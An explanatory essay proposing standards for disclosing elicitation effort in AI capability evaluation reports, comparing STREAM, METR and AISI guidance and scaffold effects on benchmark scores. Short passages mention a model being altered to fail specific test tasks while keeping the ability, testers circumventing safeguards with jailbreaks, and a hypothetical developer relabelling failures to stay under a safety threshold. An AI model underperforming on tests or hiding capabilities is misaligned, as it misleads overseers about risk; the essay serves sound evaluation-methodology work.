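# Proposed standards for disclosing elicitation effort in AI evaluation reports

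## What elicitation effort is and why reports should state it

AI developers test a new model to find out what it can do. Some tests cover ordinary uses, such as writing software. Others, called dangerous capability evaluations, check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers publish the scores in a document that accompanies the model, usually called a model card, system card or safety card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call all of these model reports and note that companies cite the results in them to support claims about how risky a model is.

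The score in a model report depends on both the model and the choices of the people who tested it. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To have it repair a program or rerun a scientific analysis, testers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (such as a command line or a web browser), a memory of what it has done, and a loop in which it acts, sees the outcome and acts again. Testers also write the prompt, choose the settings, and decide how many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) the model may use on each task. A complete set of these choices is called a configuration.

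Elicitation is the work testers do to get a trained model to show what it can do. Testers mostly look for a better configuration, but they may also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short round of further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, generating several answers and picking the best, and having model instances criticise one another's work. According to AISI, research has found gains from elicitation as large as those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

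Elicitation effort is the time, people, expertise, and computing power that testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities, along with the number of configurations they try. Under-elicitation happens when testers stop early or use the wrong methods, so the model scores lower than it would have with more or better work.

### Two scores of 40 percent

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each publish a model report with a score of 40 percent on the same test of 100 hacking tasks. Both have promised stricter safeguards for any model that reaches 50 percent. At Alder, one engineer spent an afternoon rewording the prompt and then ran the test. At Birch, a team spent two months building a scaffold, adding tools, reading through the failed attempts and fixing what they could.

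Each model solved 40 of the tasks, so a reader can conclude that each is able to solve at least that many. The reader knows much less about the other 60 tasks for Alder's model than for Birch's. The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), an independent organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, distinguish between "spurious" failures, which a small fix would remove, and "real" ones, which have no obvious remedy. Spurious failures include a bug that cuts off part of the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real failure. An afternoon's work could leave few or many spurious failures in place, and Alder's model might score 45 percent without them, or 70. Birch has had time to fix most of them, so 40 percent is probably not far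 below what a competent outsider could get from its model.

The two models' scores are equally far below the threshold, but a reader who knows that Alder spent an afternoon on elicitation and Birch spent two months has some reason to guess that Alder's model is stronger, because it reached the same score with far less help. The guess could be wrong. Alder's model might respond unusually well to plain prompts and improve little with further work, or Birch's team might have spent the two months on the wrong things.

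### One model, three scaffolds

Results from December 2025 show how much the scaffold can affect a model's score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, runs many models through the same tests with the same scaffolds. One test, described on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page, gives the model the code behind a published scientific paper. The model must install what the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard recorded a score of 42 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the project's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 33 percent with a more general one. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in a scaffold that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78 percent. The Claude Code run was also the cheapest of the three, at about $87 against $169 for CORE-Agent, so a bigger budget does not explain the higher score.

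The leaderboard team published the comparison in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, along with the effect of the same switch on three older Anthropic models.

| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Most of these figures come from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the change in the models' order matters more. Opus 4.1 comes first of the four with one scaffold and last with the other. The team was unsure why. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, might have hindered stronger ones. The team had planned to move to a new, private set of papers once a model passed 80 percent, which looked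 far off when the score was 42 percent. A few days later, with the new scaffold and some grading corrections unrelated to elicitation, the score was 95 percent.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment, which Carlini's run was not. Starace fixed his hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions for general-purpose assistants, with three attempts at each. The largest gap between scaffolds for a single model was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; if those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. One scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, which may account for part of the difference. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger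 models would depend less on their scaffolds.

The gain from a change of scaffold varies with the model, the test and the quality of the scaffold it replaces, so readers cannot reliably correct for a weak scaffold by adding a standard number of points. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard by 36 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) reports a gain of about ten points on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, from 45.9 percent under a standardised scaffold to 55.4 percent with Claude Code. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) estimated how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete, and found that Claude Code did no better than METR's default scaffolds. One plausible reason is that METR had already put a good deal of work into its own. *Frontier Lag*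 (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a claim about a model's abilities, without the conditions of elicitation, is really a claim about one testing configuration.

### Why a low score is harder to read than a high one

A developer may promise to act if a model reaches a certain score. One configuration that reaches this threshold is enough to show that the model can do so, no matter how testers found it. To show that the model is safely below the threshold, every configuration that a determined user could realistically put together must score below it. Testers will have tried only a few of these, so what their low score implies about the rest depends on how hard they looked for configurations that score higher.

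High scores can mislead too. The model may have met the answers in its training data or found a solution file left in the test environment. Testers may have adjusted the prompt on the same questions they later scored, which inflates the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns against all of these in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Testers can catch them with ordinary methods, such as reading the transcripts and keeping a separate evaluation set for the final score. Once they have done so, a high score shows that the model has the ability. The effort behind it then matters mainly for judging who else could get the same performance, since a result that took experts two months is weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

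Safety arguments usually rely on low scores. McCaslin and colleagues use the terms "rule in" and "rule out" for scores that would show, with high confidence, that a dangerous ability is present or absent. In their sample text for developers, a score below 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the level of human novices, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Such a threshold is only as reliable as the elicitation behind the score. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, Opus 4.5 scored well below 60 percent with one scaffold and well above it with another. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that readers may be unable to tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation, or safeguards that the testers did not try hard enough to get around.

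One reason METR gives for active elicitation is that people will keep eliciting a model's abilities after testing ends. A thief or an employee might fine-tune the model, and if the developer releases it widely, thousands of users will try their own prompts and tools. METR also notes that serious elicitation makes it harder for a developer to alter a model so that it fails the specific test tasks but keeps the underlying ability, which an outside evaluator may worry has happened.

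*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every score as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin above it. That seems right, but someone has to decide how large the margin should be. Ten points might be enough for Birch, while the CORE-Bench result suggests that thirty might not be enough for Alder. Without some account of the elicitation, a reader can't tell which case applies.

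### Method, limits, effort and result

What a developer could disclose about elicitation falls under four heads. The table fills them in for the two invented companies.

| | What it covers | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | What the testers did | Reworded the prompt in a standard scaffold | Built a scaffold, added tools, repaired failures |
| Limits | What the model was allowed to use | 2 million tokens and one attempt per task | 2 million tokens and one attempt per task |
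| Effort | What the testers spent | One engineer, one afternoon, 3 configurations | Four engineers, two months, 60 configurations |
| Result | How much the score moved | From 38 to 40 percent | From 22 to 40 percent, with no gain in the last three weeks |

The method is the easiest part of elicitation effort to describe, but also the easiest to describe vaguely. "We used prompting and gave the model access to tools" would be true of Birch and nearly true of Alder. A precise description lets someone else repeat the test, but it doesn't show how many alternatives the testers rejected before choosing that method.

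Limits apply to the model during the test. They include the resource ceiling, meaning the most tokens, time or money that the model may use on one task. A ceiling alone can cause a failure. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish one simulated network attack until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Limits are easy to confuse with effort because both involve computing power and attempts. The tokens and tries that a model is allowed on each task are limits, while the tokens that testers use to compare configurations and the tries they make at writing a better prompt are effort.

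Effort figures let readers compare one test with another. Starace reports that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their study of task length, and did lighter work on the others. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can complete its full elicitation procedure within a month, and warns that even then the result may be an underestimate. Alder's afternoon is short by comparison. Developers can also publish such figures with little loss of secrecy, since a rival or an attacker can't learn the method from a figure like "six engineer-weeks".

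A team can waste two months on elicitation, so how the score changed during the work is closer to what the reader wants to know than the amount of effort. Birch's score stayed flat for the last three weeks, which is better evidence of a ceiling than the two months of work, though the team might also have run out of ideas. The reader still needs to know the effort. A developer who reports only that its score rose from 22 to 40 percent could have stopped because the score was no longer improving or because the release date had arrived.

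### Who has proposed standards

Independent evaluators such as METR have written guidelines for elicitation, and METR's end with a declaration by the testers that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Government testing institutes, including AISI and the other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, have published working practices for their own staff and for outside evaluators. Signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a technical report on frontier capability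 assessments that includes proper elicitation among the things that valid findings depend on. Researchers at universities and non-profits have contributed checklists, including the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019, and STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote for reports on chemical and biological tests.

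## Describing methods versus stating effort: the STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and six co-authors published the first version of STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) in August 2025. It lists what developers should tell readers about each dangerous capability test. Its group of elicitation criteria covers the method and the limits in some detail, but a developer can satisfy all of them without stating how much work its testers did.

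### How STREAM works

Luca Righetti, a STREAM co-author, had earlier written a checklist for analysing companies' reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each built on it separately, adding the shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. They asked 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies for comments. They also had five people score two real model reports with a near-final version to see whether different readers would reach the same grades, then clarified the wording.

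Version 1 of STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can score. It leaves out red teaming, in which people probe a model freely for dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Graders may count only what appears in the model report itself, so that outsiders have all the evidence in one place. A developer that describes its prompts only in a separate blog post gets no credit for them.

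The 28 criteria fall into six groups: three on the threat each test relates to, nine on how testers built and graded the test, three on elicitation, three on the model's results, five on the human or other baseline, and five on the developer's interpretation. No test is subject to all 28, since some criteria apply only to tests that people grade, others only to tests that a model grades, and others depend on whether the test has a human baseline. Twenty apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, including the five on interpretation, which developers can answer once for the whole report.

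On each criterion, a developer earns half a point for supplying everything on the "minimum" list, and a full point for also supplying "all or most" of the items on a second list, called "full credit". A developer that misses part of the minimum normally earns nothing, even if it supplies every item on the second list. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion.

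### What developers must report about elicitation

The elicitation criteria are numbered 3.i to 3.iii. Two of the results criteria, 4.ii and 4.iii, also relate to how thoroughly testers explored what the model could do.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.i Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had all or only some of the release safeguards | If testers never used the released version, an estimate of how its abilities differ |
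| 3.ii Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | How rigorous those attempts were, or why there were none; how far refusals affected the test |
| 3.iii Surfacing capability | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers; whether they used tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning | How they designed the prompts, with examples if possible; details of the tools, scaffold and fine-tuning data; resource ceilings; sampling parameters |
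| 4.ii Uncertainty and runs | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs behind the reported score |
| 4.iii Ablations | Whether testers also ran the test under other conditions, and what happened | Clearly labelled statistics for each condition, or a reason for running none |

The estimate in 3.i can be rough, because there is no settled method for making one. A developer might run both versions on a test that neither has mastered, or write a sentence about how their training differed. The version matters because testers cannot assume that a model without safeguards is the stronger one. In one OpenAI model report, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests than the one without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing may also damage its performance.

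Criterion 3.ii covers refusal training, filters that block dangerous output, and unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. A determined attacker might get past any of these safeguards, so a low score from a well-guarded model proves little unless testers also tried to get past them. For full credit, the developer must describe how rigorous those attempts were, and McCaslin and colleagues add "e.g. in time spent". This is the only mention of testers' time in the rules on elicitation, and it is given as just one acceptable way to show rigour.

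STREAM's sample answer for 3.ii is a good example of stating effort. An invented developer reports 47 jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), 39 techniques for evading content filters and 3 for recovering unlearned knowledge. Its red team developed them over six weeks and 240 person-hours, equivalent to one person working full time. The model often refused on one test, so the safety team spent 12 more person-hours on that test. A reader could use such figures to compare two developers' effort, at least on this part of the work.

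Criterion 3.iii, on surfacing the model's abilities, is the most detailed of the three. Sampling here means how many answers testers draw from the model and which of them they score. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, they draw N answers and keep the best. Sampling parameters are settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. If testers used a publicly available scaffold, the developer only has to name it.

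McCaslin and colleagues ask for this detail because outsiders can rarely check whether testers drew out everything a model can do. A full description at least lets a reader compare the method with best practice and with what a malicious person of realistic skill might try. They note that the phrase "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than an account of the data and the training method.

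The scoring rule weakens 3.iii somewhat. A full point requires only "all or most" of the second list, so a developer could omit the resource ceiling and still earn it. That omission is serious because a low ceiling alone can cause a failure, as in AISI's simulated network attack.

### Where hours and team size appear

The sample answer for 3.iii describes another invented developer. Its testers gave the model up to 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per response, kept the best of five answers to each question, and retried questions with low scores up to three times. They connected the model to scientific databases and calculators, told it to reason step by step, and broke long laboratory protocols into smaller questions. They first tried these methods on a subset of the questions, read the transcripts for spurious failures, and then revised the prompts and scaffold.

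The same answer has three sentences on staffing. Six full-time researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks, outside red-team specialists spent 120 person-hours on adversarial prompts, and outside experts gave 40 hours of advice. At 40 hours a week, the six researchers worked 1,920 hours, which brings the total to about 2,080.

The rule doesn't require those three sentences. Appendix C, the detailed rubric for graders, splits 3.iii into twelve elements, five for the minimum and seven for full credit. None of them concerns hours, staff, expertise or the number of configurations testers tried, so a developer would earn no extra points for including the staffing sentences. The closest is a brief description of how testers designed the prompts, which a developer could write without giving any numbers.

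Developers who work from the template in Appendix A are even less likely to state their effort. The template's table for the standard elicitation strategy has rows for resource allocation, sampling and generation, scaffolding and tools, prompting, sampling parameters, fine-tuning, and ways around safeguards. The instruction for "resource allocation" is to give ceilings on context windows or inference times, so that row covers limits on the model rather than staff time. The safeguards row covers only strategies, so the template also has no place for the hours that a developer could have cited under 3.ii. The sample answer for 3.iii also omits temperature and all other sampling parameters, although the rule requires sampling parameters.

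The staffing figures in the sample are less helpful than they seem, because they cover all the tests that the company ran itself and the sample does not give the number of tests. If there were eight, the average would be 260 hours each, but the team might have spent most of its time on one difficult test and an afternoon on each of the others. The 12 hours in the safeguards example are more useful in this respect because they apply to one test.

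STREAM does include questions about people and time elsewhere, as this comparison shows.

| People involved | Number | Qualifications | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human test-takers who provide the baseline | Minimum | Minimum | Time allowed for the minimum, time spent for full credit |
| Human graders | Full credit | Minimum | Not covered |
| Staff who interpret the results before release | Not covered | Not covered | A statement for the minimum, a rough figure for full credit |
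| Staff who try to get past safeguards | Not covered | Not covered | One way to earn full credit |
| Staff who elicit the model's abilities | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

STREAM requires a developer to state how long its human test-takers had and, for full credit, how they were paid or otherwise motivated. McCaslin and colleagues reason that too little time or motivation can make people look less capable than they are, just as too little elicitation can for a model. By the same reasoning, readers also need to know how long the engineers had to work with the model.

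### Runs and ablations

Criterion 4.ii, on runs, is closer to a measure of noise than of effort. It covers only complete passes through the benchmark that contribute to the published score, not the runs testers used to choose the configuration. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a developer reports ten runs, a mean of 47.3 percent and a 95 percent confidence interval from 42.1 to 52.5. The interval reflects how much the score would vary if testers repeated the same test, but gives no information about how the model would do with a better prompt.

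Ablations are more informative. In an ablation, testers repeat a test with one part of the configuration changed or removed, to see what that part contributed. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to see how sensitive a score is to the testing conditions, and hope that routine reporting of ablations will discourage developers from publishing only the condition that suits them. This is their invented example:

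| Elicitation | Resource limit | Sampling | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% |
| Additional scaffolding | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% |
| Additional scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% |

Only the scaffolding changes between the first two rows, so a reader can attribute the 5.3-point gain to it, although the confidence intervals overlap and some of the gain could be chance. In the last row, the score rises by another 11.1 points, but the testers raised the resource limit and switched to best-of-5 sampling at the same time, so a reader can't tell from the table how much each change contributed.

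The division matters for judging risk. A gain from a higher limit would mean the model works better with more room to think, which anyone willing to pay could give it. Best-of-5 sampling raises the score even if the model is no better. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five answers is right is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A tester with the answer key can pick out the right answer, but a novice in a laboratory may not be able to, so that part of the gain might be of little use in practice. Two more rows, one with the extended limit and ordinary sampling and one with the standard limit and best-of-5, would have separated the effects.

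Even so, the table is more useful to a reader than the figure of 2,080 hours. Each stage of extra elicitation raised the score, so there is no sign that 63.7 percent is the model's ceiling. If the 60 percent threshold in McCaslin and colleagues' other sample text applied here, only the last row would fail to rule out expert-level skill. A developer that published only the first row could therefore reach a reassuring conclusion without reporting anything false.

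The main text of STREAM and its rubric differ on what earns full credit for 4.iii. In the main text, a developer that ran no ablations can earn the point by explaining why. Under the rubric, the developer must also confirm whether the published score is the highest it obtained under any condition, and state whether it checked the training data for test questions. Graders appear to follow the rubric. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used it to grade three model reports, none of which met 3.iii in full.

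The question about the highest score is useful because it discourages a developer from finding a strong configuration and publishing results from a weaker one. But the answer can't show how many configurations the developer tried, since a team that tried only one can truthfully confirm that its score is the highest it obtained.

### A week and six months

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to reporting the risks of models that companies use in-house, recommends following STREAM for chemical and biological risks so that readers can compare companies. That comparison can fail for elicitation. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, test their models on the same biology benchmark. Alder has one engineer work on elicitation for a week, while Birch has a team work on it for six months.

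Both companies test the version they later release, which earns the full point for 3.i. Neither model refuses any of the questions, so each company lists its safeguards, explains that it had no reason to attack them, and earns the full point for 3.ii.

For 3.iii, Alder's engineer takes a well-known public scaffold, adds web search, and compares a few wordings of the prompt on practice questions. Alder names the scaffold and search tool, prints the prompt, describes how the engineer chose it, says that it scored one answer per question, and gives the token limit and temperature. Alder does no fine-tuning, so this covers everything the rubric asks for under 3.iii and earns the full point. Birch's team tries sixty configurations in six months, including several scaffolds of its own, and finds that none beats the public scaffold with web search. Birch publishes the same description as Alder and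 also earns the full point.

Alder and Birch both earn the point under the rubric. Both run the benchmark ten times and report an interval, as 4.ii requires. For 4.iii, Birch reports its main ablations. Alder states that it ran none, confirms that its published score is the highest it obtained, and reports that it checked for contamination.

A week's work and six months' work can therefore both get full marks on all five criteria. Even if the two descriptions of the method are identical, Birch's low score is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability, because fifty-nine other attempts failed to do better. A description of the winning configuration leaves those attempts out. Birch's ablations would reveal some of them, but Birch gets no marks under the rubric for running ablations.

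Describing methods instead of hours is defensible because a team can waste its hours, and an outsider can check a method for obvious gaps. If Alder had used no tools, an experienced reader would notice and discount the score. A detailed description also lets others repeat the test and try to improve on it, which may be the best available check on under-elicitation.

The check works less well for dangerous capabilities, because the questions are often private and outsiders may be unable to get the version of the model without safeguards. Even with public tests, it can fail for a while. Readers of the CORE-Bench Hard results knew which scaffold Opus 4.5 had used, but they learned that the model could score much higher only after Carlini tried a different scaffold.

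### Why the authors judge reporting and not quality

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure how well developers report their tests, so a week's work can earn full marks. They state that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and they warn against using a STREAM grade to judge whether a model is safe. One advantage of this approach is that developers can adopt the standard without first agreeing on how much elicitation is enough.

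STREAM attaches the condition that a report must contain the information outside reviewers need to find its flaws. Alder's report fails that condition because its main flaw is that one engineer stopped after a week, and readers can't find that out.

McCaslin and colleagues do not explain why 3.iii leaves out time and staff, but one of the four goals they set before drafting might account for it.

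The authors did not want STREAM to add much work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves. They took advice from leading AI companies and independent evaluators, and they wrote sample answers, which showed that many criteria take only a few sentences to address. The staffing information in their sample takes three sentences. Some teams may not log their hours, but they could give a rough estimate, which STREAM already accepts for the time that staff had to interpret the results.

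STREAM also aims to avoid sensitive disclosures, and criteria that experts flagged as risky to publish were adapted or removed. A question about staffing may have been removed for this reason, but then it would be strange that the sample answer still includes staffing figures. A developer that withholds sensitive details of its elicitation can still earn credit if an independent party that has seen them vouches for the work.

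STREAM aims to keep subjective judgement to a minimum. Requiring figures for hours and staff would help, since a grader can see at once whether a report contains them. The existing requirement that developers describe their methods in "a high degree of detail" leaves more to the grader's judgement. Reed and colleagues found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable even with the rubric. For most tests, two of them graded independently, then all three met to settle disagreements, and in a few cases they had to vote.

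The most plausible reason for STREAM to leave out hours is its goal of avoiding superficial compliance, which led it to drop items whose value to outside reviewers was unclear. A company could count every meeting and computer run as elicitation, and the large total would impress readers without telling them much. But the same objection applies to time spent getting past safeguards, which STREAM accepts as a sign of rigour. A total is also harder to inflate when it is reported with the number of configurations tried and the change in score, because readers can then ask what the hours produced. The omission therefore looks more like an oversight than a decision.

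### Later versions and other domains

McCaslin and colleagues describe version 1 as a starting point and expect to update it. It was still the latest version in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues pointed out that it covers one area of risk and one kind of test, and called for similar analysis of others. Much of the standard would transfer easily. The elicitation criteria contain almost nothing specific to biology, so a developer could apply them to a hacking benchmark with few changes, but would run into the same gap.

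Uplift studies need more adaptation, because the people using the model do part of the elicitation. Two participants with the same model may get very different help from it if only one knows that they can upload photographs of a failed experiment. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run such studies, several of whom said that participants often made less use of the model than expected. In a preliminary appendix, they recommend that developers disclose what training participants received, their prior experience with AI, which models they used, whether safeguards were on, and what tools or scaffolding came with the model. This is closer to a disclosure of effort than anything in 3.iii, since training and experience are part of elicitation.

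*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which cites STREAM, covers the design that uplift studies commonly use, where researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* addresses a related problem, the lack of an agreed way to judge whether a model's safeguards work or to compare them across models. STREAM covers safeguards only as a test condition, in 3.ii.

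## Recording what was tried: guidance from METR and the government institutes

STREAM asks how testers designed their prompts, but a developer can answer by describing only the final design. A record of the search would list every configuration the testers tried, including those they rejected, along with what they changed, why, and how each change affected the score.

Birch, the hypothetical developer whose four engineers spent two months on a test of 100 hacking tasks, might have kept the record below. Its scores come from a separate set of practice tasks.

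| Configuration | Week | What changed | Why | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing (standard scaffold, plain prompt) | Starting point | 22% | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | Added a tool for reading compiled programs | The model was guessing what programs did | 29% | Yes |
| 21 | 3 | Showed the model its remaining tokens | It submitted unchecked answers with tokens to spare | 35% | Yes |
| 30 | 4 | Had a second copy of the model review each plan | Many plans contained errors | 33% | No |
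| 42 | 5 | Shortened old tool output | Long tasks overflowed the model's context | 40% | Yes |
| 43 to 60 | 6 to 8 | Eighteen other changes | Faulty reasoning remained | 34% to 40% | No |

Birch's model report would describe only configuration 42, a standard scaffold with one extra tool, a token counter, and a routine for shortening old output. A competent engineer could assemble that in a few days. Only the full table shows the eighteen later attempts that failed to beat it. An expert could also check the table for methods Birch didn't try. Birch never fine-tuned the model, for instance, so a reader who thinks fine-tuning would have helped can discount the score.

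Alder's record would have three rows, with scores of 38, 39 and 40 percent. Those gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and three rewordings of a prompt don't show how a new tool might have affected the score.

### METR: explaining the failures that remain

METR's 2024 guidelines start from a tuning set, which METR calls a "dev suite". Testers first do some basic elicitation by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and by giving it a scaffold that lets it at least reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use the strongest, or test only some of them and justify the choice.

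Testers then read the failed attempts and sort them by cause. METR distinguishes spurious failures, which have a simple fix, from real failures, which have no obvious fix, and from tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. An agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens is an example of a tradeoff. Testers must fix spurious failures wherever they appear, including in the evaluation set. They work on real failures only in the tuning set, and any in the evaluation set count against the model. They may treat tradeoffs either way.

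Testers stop working on the tuning set when they have removed every spurious failure and dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important. This rule ties the amount of elicitation to its results. One developer might need a week and another three months, but their scores would be easier to compare than those of two teams that each stopped after a month.

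The rule depends on testers honestly separating spurious failures from real ones. Suppose Alder reads its 60 failed tasks and finds 15 spurious failures. METR allows testers to fix the problem and rerun the task, to patch the failure and let the model continue, or to count the run as a success. If Alder counts the 15 runs as successes, its score rises from 40 to 55 percent and passes the 50 percent threshold at which it promised stricter safeguards. Alder could avoid having to add those safeguards by calling the 15 failures real.

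METR gives some tests for whether a model's habits are to blame for a spurious failure. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct the failure, and the same mistake should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses. When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as it expects.

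An outside reviewer can check the sorting by reading the transcripts from the evaluation set. Every failed run needs a written summary of what went wrong. METR also lists four grounds for letting a failure stand:

- It did not appear in the tuning set.
- It was a real failure that the testers tried and failed to fix there.
- It was a tradeoff that they fixed there, but the fix did not carry over.
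- It remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes.

All four are claims about work on the tuning set, but the reviewer has only the transcripts from the evaluation set. To check that Birch tried to fix the model's faulty plans, the reviewer would need the row for configuration 30. METR's procedure relies on a record of the search, but the guidelines don't call for testers to hand one over.

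In a final report, testers explain why the agent fell short on each imperfect run in the evaluation set and list any warning signs. One warning sign is a much higher score on the tuning set than on the evaluation set, which suggests that testers fitted the configuration to the tuning set. Another is a score that drops significantly after testers exclude or repeat runs, which METR treats as evidence of gaming. Testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that their safety margin covers any gains that later elicitation might bring.

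METR's example protocol turns the first declaration into a testable question, "could another team rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks?" METR suggests having another team try. If a second team spends a week on Alder's model and raises the score from 40 to 60, Alder's declaration was wrong, no matter how many hours Alder had logged.

The protocol also depends on how much elicitation work a score already reflects, which METR does not ask testers to report. Before comparing a score with a safety threshold, testers adjust it for what some number of months of further elicitation might add. Three more months would probably add much more to Alder's score than to Birch's. METR designed the procedure to cost no more than a few million dollars, but it does not require testers to state what they spent.

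It is more exact about the resource ceiling. The model's computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need. If a task takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour, the model gets at least $1,600. Two developers who follow this rule on the same tasks will have similar ceilings, even if they put in very different amounts of effort.

METR's guidelines recommend that testers apply their whole procedure to a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check whether the score is in line with expectations. This check could directly reveal a difference in effort. If Alder and Birch both ran it on the same public model, and Alder got 31 percent while Birch got 48, readers would have a measure of how good each team is at elicitation. The measure is imperfect because a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another, as the CORE-Bench Hard results showed.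 But METR doesn't include the reference score in its list of items for the final report.

### AISI: reporting what did not work

AISI published its elicitation protocol in July 2025, after its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising practice across the institute. The protocol is a checklist that aims for scientific rigour, knowledge sharing within the institute, and what AISI calls elicitation craftsmanship.

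For rigour, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against leakage between tuning and test data. The baseline matters for any record of the search because, without the 22 percent in Birch's first row, a reader couldn't tell whether two months of work had added eighteen points or none.

Under craftsmanship, the checklist covers finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and "exhausting" the prompt techniques that might help. AISI's post doesn't specify how many techniques or hours would count as exhausting them. AISI describes the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms that a working group coordinates.

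AISI's knowledge-sharing aim is for researchers to report both positive and negative results in consistent formats, which the other documents mostly leave out. A negative result is a technique that did not raise the score, such as Birch's use of a second copy of the model to review plans. AISI wants these reports so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Outsiders could also use them to interpret a low score, since a list of failed techniques is direct evidence about how much room for improvement remains.

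AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what malicious actors with different levels of skill, subject knowledge and computing budget could get from a model. A record with one row per change would help here too, since almost anyone could copy Birch's token counter, while the tool for reading compiled programs might take a specialist to build. But Birch added the counter on top of the tool, so the record would not give the score an amateur could reach with the counter alone, which would take an ablation to measure.

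### NIST's draft: settings, item-level results and transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and outside evaluators. The draft covers tests that software can score automatically. Its nine practices fall into three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results.

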